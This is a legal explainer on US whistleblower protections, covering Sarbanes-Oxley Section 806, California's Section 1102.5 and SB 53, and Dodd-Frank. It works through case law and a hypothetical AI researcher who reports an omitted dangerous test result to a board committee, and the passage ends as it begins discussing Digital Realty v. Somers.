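# Legal Protection for Employees Who Report Safety Concerns to Company Boards or to Regulators

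## Who an employee can tell, and what legal protection means

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish employees for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work. In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures have passed many separate laws for private companies rather than a single one. These laws cover securities fraud, consumer products, money laundering, trucking, hospitals and, since January 2026, the most powerful AI models. Each law specifies which employers it covers, what a report can be about and who can receive it. An employee who gives the same facts to a manager, a board member and a federal agency may therefore be protected for only one of those reports.

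### The at-will rule

The statutes matter because they make exceptions to "at will" employment, the rule in every state except Montana. Ali (2026) explains in *Filling in the Gap* that, unless a contract provides otherwise, an at-will employer can dismiss an employee at any time, without notice or a reason, and the employee can quit on the same terms. The Economic Policy Institute notes that employers may usually fire workers for what they say, and judges apply the exceptions unevenly.

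Ali's opening case shows that the rule can leave someone who reports a danger unprotected. Catherine Coward had worked for eight years as a psychiatric nurse at a Georgia hospital when a patient attempted suicide during her shift. Management asked the staff on duty for statements, and Coward told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible. The hospital fired her, and she lost her claim under Georgia's whistleblower statute because the understaffing broke no law.

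Under a whistleblower statute, a company may still dismiss an at-will employee for a poor reason or for none, but not for making a report that meets the statute's conditions. Lawyers call such a report "protected activity", and they call firing, demotion, threats or other harm done because of it "retaliation". This protection seldom prevents a dismissal, but it lets the employee seek remedies afterwards, such as reinstatement and lost pay, by bringing a claim and proving it.

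Judges have also created an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. It began with a 1959 California case in which a union fired an employee for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. By the 1980s it was a regular part of employment litigation, but Georgia does not recognize it and many other states read it narrowly. In a 2023 case that Ali recounts, a West Virginia cable technician had reported coworkers for sabotaging telephone lines to earn overtime, and alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency while the lines were down. The sabotage was a crime under state law, but the technician lost because the court classed it as a property crime that involved no substantial public policy. A statute, if one applies, gives an employee with a safety concern more reliable protection than this exception does.

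A hypothetical researcher works at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Before a release, the researcher ran a test in which the model gave expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company then published its safety report on the model without that result. The researcher believes the omission will lead readers to think the model is safer than it is, and writes to the chair of the board's safety committee. The chair holds no other position at the company and has never supervised anyone there. If the company fires the researcher over the letter, the at-will rule allows the firing unless an exception covers the letter.

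### What the employee has to show

The statutes differ in wording, but courts apply much the same tests under each. The law must cover the employer, the worker and the subject of the report. The employee's belief must meet the law's standard, the recipient must be one the law lists, and the report must have come before the retaliation. A claim usually fails if any one of these requirements isn't met.

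The quickest question to settle is often whether a law covers the employer and the worker. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers only public employees, while the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers private ones too. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main federal law on reports of corporate fraud, applies chiefly to publicly traded companies and their contractors. California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but not contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats the exclusion of contractors as a serious gap in AI, where developers often hire outsiders to test models for dangerous behavior. A contractor who works full time for one company might still persuade a court to count them as an employee. The invented researcher is already an employee, so the remaining question is whether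 the developer is publicly traded.

Coward's claim failed because of its subject matter. Most state laws protect only reports of conduct that is illegal or that the employee reasonably believes is illegal, and Section 1102.5, in FindLaw's text, likewise covers only violations of a statute, rule or regulation. A few states go further. New York also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law, and Maine protects good-faith reports of conditions that put anyone's health or safety at risk. California has a broader rule for health care workers who report on patient safety, and its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, adds one for certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The researcher's letter can be read as a warning about a dangerous model or as a report that the company published a misleading document, and different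 laws apply to each reading.

The employee usually needs only a "reasonable belief", even if it turns out to be wrong. The employee must actually have believed that the conduct was unlawful (or dangerous, where the statute covers dangers), and a person with the same training and knowledge could have believed it too. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit applied this test to Section 806 in a 2013 case against Lockheed Martin, which the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* summarizes. The employee's expertise affects whether the belief was reasonable. In *Stewart v. Doral Financial* (2014), the chief accountant of a financial company had written to the board's audit committee about expected misreporting, and the court considered what a reasonable person in that post would have thought. Another federal court held the same year that an employee need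 only identify the conduct, not the law it broke. The researcher ran the missing test and knows what the result meant, which helps show that the belief was both sincere and reasonable. A colleague who had only heard about the test would have a weaker case.

Whether the law protects a report can depend on who receives it. When California enacted Section 1102.5 in 1984, it protected only reports to government and law enforcement agencies. The legislature added recipients inside the company in 2013. *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023), a California Supreme Court opinion, concerns a bartender who complained to a nightclub's owner in 2014 about wages for three shifts. The owner fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. The trial court applied the old text and rejected her Section 1102.5 claim because she had told her employer and not an agency. The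 appeals court applied the new text but also rejected the claim, reasoning that an employee cannot "disclose" to an owner what the owner already knows. The Supreme Court reversed and held that such a report counts as a disclosure. In California, then, the researcher would not lose protection because the committee chair had already seen the test result.

Under other laws, an employee who reports to the wrong recipient can still go unprotected. Some state statutes require the employee to go to a supervisor before the government, as Ali points out, and others require a report to the government first. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, protects securities whistleblowers only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

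An employer cannot fire someone because of a report that does not yet exist, so the report normally has to come first. Several legislatures have extended protection to employees who are fired before they can report. The Consumer Product Safety Act, as reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, covers an employee who "is about to provide" information. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation based on the employer's belief that an employee "may disclose" something, and New York protects a threat to disclose. If the researcher told a coworker about the planned letter and lost the job before sending it, the claim would depend on wording like this. A report made after dismissal can also be protected, but only against what the employer does next. In 2015 a federal court in New York let a former Dish Network vice president proceed with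 a claim that the company had blacklisted him after he left, and the court counted testimony he had given since leaving as protected activity.

### What each recipient can do with a report

Lawyers divide reports into internal ones, which stay inside the company, and external ones, which go to a government agency, a law enforcement body or a legislator. The people who can receive an internal report have very different powers.

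A manager directs the employee's daily work and can correct a problem within the team, pass it upward or do nothing. Compliance staff investigate possible breaches of law or company policy, but they usually need someone more senior to act. LawAI cautions that company lawyers who run a reporting channel owe their duty to the company, not to the person reporting. Officers are the senior executives, such as the chief executive, who run the company under the board's authority. An officer could have the missing result added to the safety report within a day, but may also be the person who removed it.

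Directors are the members of the board. Together they appoint and remove the chief executive, and they can commission an investigation that the executives do not control. A single director has little power to give orders and works mostly by persuading the others. Some directors are also officers. The rest, called non-executive or outside directors, have no other job at the company. This is meant to make them impartial, but Moberly (2006), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers*, describes how it also leaves them less informed. They give the company a small part of their time and learn most of what they know from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Some bad news never reaches the board because subordinates feel loyal to senior management, assume the board wants only figures, or think everybody already knows.

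Regulators can act against the company's wishes, within the limits of their mandates. The SEC can bring enforcement actions, and when a report leads to sanctions above $1 million, it pays the person who reported between 10% and 30% of the money, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Regulators' powers over AI dangers are weaker. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate agency, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports from developers but has no clear power to make them change what they are doing.

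The committee chair in the invented case may be a sensible person to tell, but does not clearly fit the legal categories of people who can receive a protected report. The U.S. Code's *Title 18*, which contains Section 806, protects an internal report to someone with "supervisory authority over the employee" or to another person "working for the employer" who can investigate or end misconduct. California's wording is tighter in one respect, because Section 1102.5 covers a person with authority over the employee or "another employee" with power to act, and SB 53, in FindLaw's text, has "another covered employee". A chief executive who sits on the board fits all of these descriptions, but an outside director does not supervise the researcher and is not on the staff. In *Moody v. American National Insurance*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected the claim of an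 insurance agent who said he was the equivalent of an employee because he sat on an advisory board. Proskauer's *Texas District Court Dismisses SOX Whistleblower Claim for Lack of Employer-Employee Relationship* quotes the court as saying it was "hornbook law" that a director is not an employee simply by holding the position. But that case was about who may sue, which is a separate question from who may receive a report.

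The researcher has respectable arguments. "Working for" may be broader than "employed by". Wofford, a litigator at the firm now called WilmerHale, suggested in the early years of Section 806 that the phrase could cover a company's auditor or outside counsel, and a director is at least as close to the company as they are. The board as a whole also has authority over everyone who works at the company, even if no single director does. And California courts read the Labor Code liberally in favor of employees, as Liu repeats in the nightclub case. The chief accountant in *Stewart* had written to the chair of the audit committee. The Department of Labor's summary records a dispute over his belief but none over his choice of recipient, though a point that nobody argued is weak precedent. Congress could have avoided most of the difficulty with plainer drafting, as in the Consumer Product Safety Act,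 which protects information given "to the employer".

### Inside or outside

People have long disagreed about where employees should take their reports. The argument for reporting internally is that the company can fix problems early, because it has the facts, the staff and the power to act at once. A researcher's letter might lead to a corrected safety report within days, while an agency could take months to open a file. When the SEC was designing its reward program, some commenters wanted it to require internal reporting. According to Mondaq's *Living with the SEC's Whistleblower Rules*, one asked that employees first show they had tried in good faith to use the company's own channels, up to its audit committee. The SEC (2011) had not proposed this requirement, and the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, worried that the rules might already be "overly deferential" to companies'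 internal programs.

The argument for external reports is that they reach someone the company does not control, such as a regulator, who answers to the public and has no stake in the company's targets. Moberly's main example is Enron, the energy company that restated its earnings for every year from 1997 to 2001 just before it went bankrupt. Many lower-level employees had seen some of the fraud, but few spoke up. When employees did speak up in the corporate scandals of those years, executives typically blocked or softened the message before it reached the board or the government.

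The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires public companies to give employees a way to report directly to the independent directors on the board's audit committee, bypassing executives while keeping the report inside the company. Moberly considers this an improvement on earlier law and suggests ways to strengthen it. The researcher took a similar route, though to a different committee. The policy case for protecting this kind of report is perhaps the strongest for any internal report, but the wording of the main anti-retaliation statutes fits it badly.

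| Law | Recipients it names | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Section 806 (federal) | A federal regulatory or law enforcement agency; a member or committee of Congress; a person with supervisory authority over the employee; another person working for the employer with authority to investigate, discover or terminate misconduct | U.S. Code |
| Dodd-Frank, securities provisions (federal) | The SEC | Congressional Research Service |
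| SB 53 (California) | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a person with authority over the covered employee; another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue | FindLaw |
| Section 1102.5 (California) | A government or law enforcement agency; a person with authority over the employee; another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation; a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry | FindLaw |
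| General whistleblower law (New York) | A supervisor; a public body | Ali |

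## Telling directors or managers under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, the year after Enron collapsed. Congressional investigators had learned that employees of Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, faced retaliation when they tried to report misconduct, and that outside lawyers had told Enron's officials the law generally allowed such retaliation. Congress blamed a "corporate code of silence" that discouraged people from going to the FBI or the SEC, or even from reporting fraud internally. *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (Ginsburg, 2014), a Supreme Court opinion on whom Section 806 protects, recounts this history.

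Section 806 protects internal reports as well as external ones. A lawyer for the hypothetical researcher who wrote to the chair of a board's safety committee would try it before any other federal law. The researcher would have to show that the section covers the company, that the chair is a protected recipient, and that the letter concerned one of six kinds of violation.

### Which employers it covers

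The section applies to companies that have registered securities under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as companies listed on American stock exchanges must. It also applies to companies that must file reports with the SEC under section 15(d) of that act, usually because they have sold securities to the public. These companies may have no traded shares, and many are mutual funds. In 2010 Congress extended coverage to credit-rating agencies recognized by the SEC and to any subsidiary or affiliate whose financial information appears in a covered company's consolidated financial statements, which combine the accounts of a corporate group.

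Among the large AI developers, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies. Section 806 protects their AI staff, even those employed by a consolidated subsidiary. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. An employee dismissed that spring would have had no direct claim under the section, but one dismissed in December could have a claim. The December employee might have one even if they made their report before the listing, since the section forbids a covered company to retaliate "because of any lawful act done by the employee" and sets no date for the act.

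Section 806 covers xAI's employees if SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, has registered securities or a duty to file reports and includes xAI in its consolidated accounts. OpenAI's staff have direct coverage only if OpenAI itself has registered securities or a reporting duty. Microsoft owns a minority stake in OpenAI, and a lawyer could argue that this makes OpenAI an "affiliate" within the 2010 wording. The argument is weak, because a minority investor ordinarily records its share of the other company's profit or loss without consolidating the accounts. Employees can check a company's status in the SEC's public database, where covered companies file annual and quarterly reports.

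### Employees of contractors

An employee of a private company may still be protected if that company does work for a public one, as the Supreme Court decided in *Lawson*. Jackie Hosang Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds came under Section 806 because they filed reports with the SEC, but like nearly all mutual funds, they had no employees of their own.

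Lawson, a senior director of finance who had worked at the firm for 14 years, complained about accounting methods that she believed overstated the cost of running the funds. She alleged that the firm then made her job so bad that she had to leave. Zang, a portfolio manager, alleged that the firm fired him for reporting inaccuracies in a draft SEC filing about some of the funds. The firm argued that Section 806 protects only a public company's own employees. A federal trial judge rejected that reading, a divided appeals court accepted it, and in March 2014 the Supreme Court sided with the employees.

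Ginsburg began with the section's wording. Reduced to its relevant words, it provides that no contractor may discharge an employee, which ordinarily means the contractor's own employee. Contractors can seldom fire anyone else's. The remedies also fit this reading, because a contractor could hardly reinstate a worker at another company. Ginsburg also pointed to events surrounding Enron. Merrill Lynch replaced an analyst whose neutral rating of Enron's stock had angered the company's executives. UBS PaineWebber fired a broker within hours of a complaint from Enron that he had advised some of its employees to sell their shares.

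The dissenting justices objected that the same grammatical reading would protect an executive's babysitter or gardener. Ginsburg accepted that it would, but doubted that many household workers come across evidence of corporate fraud. She noted that Congress could amend the section if such workers filed large numbers of complaints with the Labor Department.

The Court did not settle how far the rule extends. Lawson and Zang suggested that a "contractor" is someone whose work for the public company lasts a significant time. A federal appeals court had similarly observed in 2010 that buying a box of rubber bands from Wal-Mart does not bring a private business under the section. The federal government instead proposed limiting the rule to reports about the contractor's work for the public company. Ginsburg saw no need to choose, because Lawson and Zang would pass any of these tests.

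Lower courts have since had to decide how far *Lawson* extends. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim of an employee who had accused his employer, a private contractor, of overbilling the drug company Merck. Merck was a public company, but it was the alleged victim, and the court did not read *Lawson* to cover a private firm's fraud against a public customer.

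In AI, these rules matter most to the outside firms that developers hire to test their models. LawAI criticized California's laws for leaving contractors out, and Section 806 fills part of that gap. Suppose a listed developer hires a private testing firm for a year, and one of the firm's employees reports to a supervisor that the developer has misdescribed the results to investors. If the testing firm fires the employee for it, the employee's claim would closely resemble Zang's. A self-employed tester would have more trouble, because the section protects only "an employee". Staff at a private developer that supplies its model to a listed company might also rely on *Lawson*, but after *Gibney* their claim would be safer with a link to fraud on that company's shareholders.

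### Who can receive the report

Section 806 protects employees who give information to a federal agency, to Congress, or to certain people inside the company. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (2011), Judge Silverman held for the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, that the section covers reports only to the recipients it names. A separate clause protects employees who file, testify in or assist a legal proceeding about one of the listed violations, and that clause has no list of recipients.

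Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann joined a Boeing audit group in January 2007 to check the company's computer systems for compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That April a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* contacted them about Boeing's compliance, and both eventually gave company information to the newspaper. Boeing, whose policy forbade such disclosures, fired them after an investigation. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the two auditors relied on the section's protection for anyone who acts to "cause information to be provided" to a listed recipient. Information leaked to a newspaper could eventually reach such recipients, including regulators and members of Congress.

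The court rejected the argument. Accepting it would have made the list nearly pointless, since an official might see almost any publication. An employee who reports securities fraud to a journalist therefore has no claim under Section 806 based on that disclosure, even if the story is accurate. The auditors lost only because of whom they told, even though their subject was close to the center of what the act regulates.

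Reporting to a manager is much safer than reporting to an outside director. The Act covers reports to a person with "supervisory authority over the employee", which includes the employee's own manager and more senior managers up the same line. It also covers reports to another person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate or end misconduct, such as a compliance officer or an internal investigator. An outside director may not fit either description.

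The argument over outside directors usually concerns the second description. A director on the audit committee can easily meet the "authority to investigate" part, because listed companies must have complaint procedures for that committee, and these imply that its members can order an investigation. A safety committee's powers depend on what the board has given it. If its charter, the document that sets out its duties, lets it commission inquiries or question staff, its chair probably has "authority to investigate" too. It is harder to establish that an outside director is "working for the employer".

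A passage in *Lawson* helps employees who report to directors. The Fidelity plaintiffs had warned that, under the firm's reading of the Act, it could fire an employee for telling the funds' directors or lawyers about material falsehoods in SEC filings. Ginsburg found it "implausible" that Congress meant to leave such an employee without a remedy, which assumes that a report to directors can be protected. The directors in that example were not even on the board of the employee's own firm, as they would be in the researcher's case.

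The passage is still weak authority, because the Court was deciding whether contractors' employees have any protection, and nobody had asked it to interpret the list of recipients. Lawyers call such a remark dictum, and lower courts may follow it but don't have to.

Each side can draw an argument from an older statute. Congress modeled Section 806 on a 2000 aviation law known as AIR 21, which protects airline workers who give information to their "employer" or to federal authorities. A letter to the board would easily count as information given to the employer. The Senate committee's report described the new protections as tracking AIR 21's "as closely as possible", and Ginsburg relied on this when she read the two laws alike. But Congress described the internal recipients in Section 806 more narrowly than "employer", and a company would argue that the change was deliberate. Ginsburg's method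 supports the company on this point, since she refused to read into Section 806 words that Congress had used elsewhere but left out of it.

The phrase that the Boeing auditors relied on without success may be more useful to someone who writes to a director. If the committee chair forwards the researcher's letter to the company's head of compliance, the researcher has arguably caused information to reach a person who works for the employer and can investigate. The chair need only forward the letter for it to reach a listed recipient, and a board member can be expected to do that. A newspaper story, by contrast, passes through an editor and the public before any official acts on it. The argument fails if the chair keeps the letter private, although the researcher may most need protection in that situation.

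Past cases suggest that companies seldom contest this point. The general counsel in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad*, like the chief accountant in *Stewart*, had written to his company's audit committee, and the employee in *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* had complained to both the audit committee and the SEC. The main disputes in those cases were about other issues.

The law on outside directors is therefore unsettled. A court would probably protect a report of suspected accounting fraud to an audit committee, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sends employees to that committee and it would be strange to let companies fire them for going. The act gives a safety committee no such role, so the researcher could not use this argument and would rely more on a broad reading of "working for". The doubt largely disappears if the director is also the chief executive, or if a manager receives the same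 report.

### What the report has to be about

The section covers reports of four federal fraud crimes and two broader categories of violation. None of the six mentions safety. The examples in the last column of the table are hypothetical.

| Violation | What it involves | How a safety report might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mail fraud | A scheme to get money or property by deception, using the mail | A manufacturer posts a false safety certificate to win a contract |
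| Wire fraud | The same kind of scheme, using telephone or electronic messages | A developer emails a customer that its model lacks a dangerous ability which tests have found |
| Bank fraud | A scheme to defraud a bank or similar institution | A company gives a lender false safety results to obtain a loan |
| Securities or commodities fraud | A scheme to defraud someone in connection with securities or commodities | Executives hide a safety failure to keep up the share price |
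| Breach of an SEC rule or regulation | Among other things, false or misleading disclosure to investors | An annual report describes a danger as possible after the company has confirmed it |
| Breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders | Deception of a company's owners under another federal statute | A filing before a shareholder vote conceals a safety failure |

Business groups complained in *Lawson* that including mail, wire and bank fraud could extend the Act's protection to employees whose work had nothing to do with investors. Ginsburg answered that they had found no contractor's employee who had sued over anything but shareholder fraud. Their one example was the Lockheed Martin case, in which an employee of a public company won after reporting suspected mail and wire fraud. If an employee of a listed AI developer reports that the company lied to customers about a model's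 safety to get their money, that report may therefore be more likely to be protected than it first appears.

Section 806 does not protect an employee who reports only a danger. Congress modeled it on AIR 21, which protects airline workers who report violations relating to "air carrier safety", and kept much of that law's structure and its enforcement procedure, but not its focus on safety. An engineer who reports a dangerous product to the managers of a listed manufacturer must therefore connect the danger to a fraud to be protected under Section 806, while an airline mechanic who reports a breach of the rules on wing inspections needs no such connection under AIR 21.

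Christian Nielsen, a fire engineering manager, could not make that connection in the Second Circuit case *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014). According to the National Law Review, his duties included reviewing other engineers' plans against "applicable fire safety standards". He complained that a subordinate had allowed designs to be marked as approved before anyone had reviewed them, and he alleged that the company fired him for complaining. Orrick's *Second Circuit Rejects Definitively and Specifically Standard But Upholds Dismissal of SOX* (2014) recounts that the trial judge dismissed the claim under a test that courts had used for years, which required an employee's complaint to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed violations.

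The appeals court abandoned the test, holding that Nielsen's complaints at work did not have to match a listed violation so exactly, but he still lost. His lawsuit had to make it plausible that he reasonably believed the conduct was such a violation, and according to the summary in Justia's *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corp* (2014), it did not. Nielsen had called the company's conduct "fraudulent business practices", but that label did not connect a drawing that nobody had checked to a deception of the kind the section covers.

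Under the ruling, the researcher's letter need not cite a statute or use the word "fraud". But a researcher who is fired and sues will still have to explain why someone with the same training would have thought a listed violation was taking place. In *Ziparo v. CSX* (2021), a railroad case excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, the same appeals court traced this requirement to the words "reasonably believes" in Section 806.

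Employees who report false financial accounts start from a better position than Nielsen, who had to explain how an engineering failure deceived shareholders, because misleading accounts can themselves be the deception. In *Luong v. Super Micro Computer, Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a former employee alleged that Super Micro and its chief executive had retaliated against him for reporting misleading accounting and other misconduct. The judge denied the defendants' motion to dismiss, but that early ruling does not establish that the retaliation happened.

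### When a danger becomes a securities matter

A safety problem can become a securities problem when the company makes public statements about safety. In broad terms, a company commits securities fraud if it knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about a fact they would consider important. A half-truth can mislead them, so a company that describes its testing may not leave out something that makes the description misleading, though it has no general duty to publish every bad test result.

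The SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company at the center of a major hacking campaign called SUNBURST, and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. It alleged that they had misled investors about the company's security, and that poor security was a failure of the "internal accounting controls" that public companies must maintain. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reports that in July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the accounting-controls claim. The judge held that those controls do not include cybersecurity. The claim over public statements about the security program survived, but the SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, before trial.

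The same distinction might decide a similar case about an AI model. Weak safeguards would be hard to describe as an accounting failure, but a public document that calls them strong when the company's own tests have shown otherwise is closer to the claim that survived.

Warnings to investors can mislead as well. Listed companies publish long accounts of the risks they face, usually saying what "could" or "may" happen. Shareholders sued Facebook, now Meta, alleging that it had described a risk as purely hypothetical after the event had already occurred. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed. Meta appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that a company need not mention past events that pose no known risk to its business. Faruqi & Faruqi, a law firm, says most of the justices seemed skeptical at the hearing in November 2024. The Court then dismissed the appeal without deciding it, which left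 the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place.

Other investor suits have concerned products and compliance. In *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge allowed part of a suit against Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and other senior figures to proceed. In May 2026 investors were still pursuing claims that Meta had misled them about how safe its platforms were for young users. Their complaint drew on more than 270 internal documents and 18 sworn depositions, according to MLex's *Investors defend US complaint against Meta over 'Facebook Files'* (2026). In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Gonsalves v. Block, Inc* (2026), a suit over statements about compliance at Cash App, a payment service.

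Investors and the SEC brought these cases, and the judges were deciding only whether the claims could continue, so the rulings are limited evidence of fraud. That matters less to an employee who has lost a job, because the employee has to prove only that it was reasonable to think the company deceived someone. If a judge has found a similar claim by investors plausible, the company will struggle to argue that the employee's belief was unreasonable. This comparison works only if the company's statements in the two cases are alike. A precise claim about test results is much easier to prove false than a slogan about taking safety seriously, which courts tend to treat as too vague to mislead anyone.

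The researcher's letter has a fair chance of meeting this part of the test if the developer is listed. Investors could well consider the omitted test result important, since it might delay the release or bring lawsuits. If the company's annual report also said that a future model might help with biological weapons, the situation would closely resemble the Facebook case. The company would reply that the safety report was a technical document for specialists and that investors paid no attention to it. It might add that the researcher, a scientist and not an accountant, was thinking about biological weapons and never about shareholders.

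That last reply could seriously weaken the researcher's case, because the researcher must actually have believed that a listed violation was taking place. A letter that describes only the danger gives a court little evidence of that belief, so it helps if the letter also describes the omission and explains that people outside the company are relying on the published report.

### Baig v. Meta

A case in California has tested these rules on internal security warnings. Attaullah Baig joined WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021. He describes himself as its former head of security, a title that Meta disputes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he alleges that some 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were taking over the accounts of about 100,000 users a day. Baig believed that these failures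 breached securities law and an order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Under that order, Meta had paid a $5 billion penalty and promised stronger privacy safeguards.

Baig wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024. He later told Zuckerberg that he had reported Meta to the SEC. He alleges that Meta fired him soon afterwards. Meta says the Labor Department dismissed his complaint. He sued in federal court in 2025.

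Baig's choice of recipients was about as safe as Section 806 allows. The SEC is a federal agency, and Zuckerberg is the chairman of Meta's board and its chief executive, with authority over every employee. But on March 23, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the claim because of problems with the subject of his reports, though she left him free to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that she found he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosure, and had not given facts to support the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud.

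Baig also argued that WhatsApp's security failures were failures of internal accounting controls. Beeler rejected that argument too, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, much as the New York judge had in the SolarWinds case. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) reports that Baig said he was fired for raising possible violations of the FTC order, but that order could not support his claim either. Because the FTC is not the SEC, a breach of its order falls within Section 806 only if it also involves one of the six listed violations.

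The decision is a trial judge's ruling on one complaint, and other courts need not follow it. It is still a warning for staff at AI developers, because Baig's position was much like theirs. He was a technical specialist at a listed company who told its top leadership about a serious danger to users. If his reports had focused on a particular statement to investors that the security failures made false, they would have supplied much of what Beeler found missing.

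By late October 2026 Baig had filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta was urging the court to dismiss the case permanently. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports Meta's arguments that the new version repeats theories the court has already rejected, and that Baig still has not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports. An employee who bypasses such managers and reports to a director could face the second argument too, especially if the director keeps the report confidential.

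## Telling the SEC under the Dodd-Frank Act, and Digital Realty v. Somers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave securities whistleblowers a second source of federal protection. In some ways it is more generous than Section 806. Employees can sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department first, they have years to do it, and they can recover double their lost pay. It also covers private companies. But since the Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty v. Somers* in 2018, Dodd-Frank has protected only employees who report to the SEC before the company retaliates. The researcher who wrote only to the chair of the board's safety committee has no claim under it.

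### The definition and the disclosures clause

The case arose because two parts of the same section, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6, were hard to reconcile. The section's opening definitions define a "whistleblower" as an individual who provides "information relating to a violation of the securities laws to the Commission" (the SEC) in a manner that the SEC sets by rule.

The section later forbids employers to retaliate against "a whistleblower" for three kinds of lawful act. The first two are giving information to the SEC and testifying or assisting in an SEC investigation or case that grows out of that information. The third, set out in the disclosures clause, led to the dispute in Digital Realty. It is making disclosures that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the securities laws or certain other laws "required or protected".

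Suppose an accountant at a listed company is fired for telling a supervisor about false accounts. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to supervisors, so the disclosures clause appears to apply. But the accountant never told the SEC and so does not meet the definition of a whistleblower. If that definition controls, the clause does not protect the accountant. For the clause to apply, a court would have to give "whistleblower" a meaning that Congress did not write into the statute.

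The SEC (2011) chose the reading that favored employees when it published its first rules for the program. It used one definition for rewards, which required a report to the SEC, and a wider one for retaliation, which also covered people who had made any disclosure listed in the clause. The wider definition protected the accountant. This suited the agency, which wanted a reward program that did not draw every report away from companies' own compliance staff. The SEC (2015) later stated in an interpretation that protection from retaliation did not depend on following its formal procedures for submitting tips.

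### The courts of appeals disagree

Khaled Asadi was GE Energy's executive for Iraq, based in Amman, Jordan. In 2010 Iraqi officials told him they were worried that the company had hired a woman close to a senior official to win favor in joint venture talks. Asadi thought this might breach the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the federal law against bribing foreign officials, and reported the concern to his supervisor and the company's regional ombudsperson. He soon received a "surprisingly negative" performance review. The company pressed him to accept a smaller role, and about a year after his reports it fired him by email, citing its right to dismiss an at-will employee.

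Asadi had not told the SEC, and he conceded that he did not meet the statutory definition. He argued that the disclosures clause protected him anyway. Several trial courts had accepted that argument in other cases, and the SEC's rule supported it. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the argument in *Khaled Asadi v. G.E. Energy (USA), L.L.C* (Elrod, 2013).

Elrod reads the definition as specifying who is protected, and the three clauses as specifying which of that person's acts the employer may not punish. Asadi's argument would have been stronger if Congress had forbidden retaliation against an "employee" or an "individual", but Congress wrote "whistleblower" throughout.

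Elrod also had to show that the disclosures clause still had a purpose, because courts try not to read a law in a way that makes part of it useless. The opinion gives the example of a manager who discovers a violation and reports it the same day to the chief executive and to the SEC. The chief executive, who doesn't know about the SEC report, immediately fires the manager. The first clause doesn't protect the manager, since the company did not act because of the SEC report, but the disclosures clause does because it covers the report to the chief executive.

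Two years later the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reached the opposite result in *Berman v. Neo@Ogilvy*. Daniel Berman was finance director of an advertising agency and had reported accounting practices internally. The agency fired him in April 2013. He went to the audit committee of its parent company that August and to the SEC in October. By then, the deadline for some of his Sarbanes-Oxley claims had passed.

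A majority of the judges, with one dissenting, thought the definition fit the clause so poorly that the statute was ambiguous. Drafters had added the disclosures clause late, while Congress was reconciling the House and Senate bills, and might not have noticed how the definition would affect it. The majority doubted that many employees would report to their company and the SEC at the same time. They also noted that Sarbanes-Oxley requires some auditors and lawyers to report internally before they go to the SEC, and that a company could fire them in between. The court therefore deferred to the SEC's rule, as courts then did with ambiguous statutes under a doctrine called Chevron deference.

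The SEC also defended its rule in other courts. In its 2015 brief to the Eighth Circuit in *Beacom v. Oracle*, the agency warned that the narrow reading could deny Dodd-Frank protection even to people who reported a securities violation outside their company, if they first went to the Justice Department or to FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, instead of the SEC.

### Somers's case

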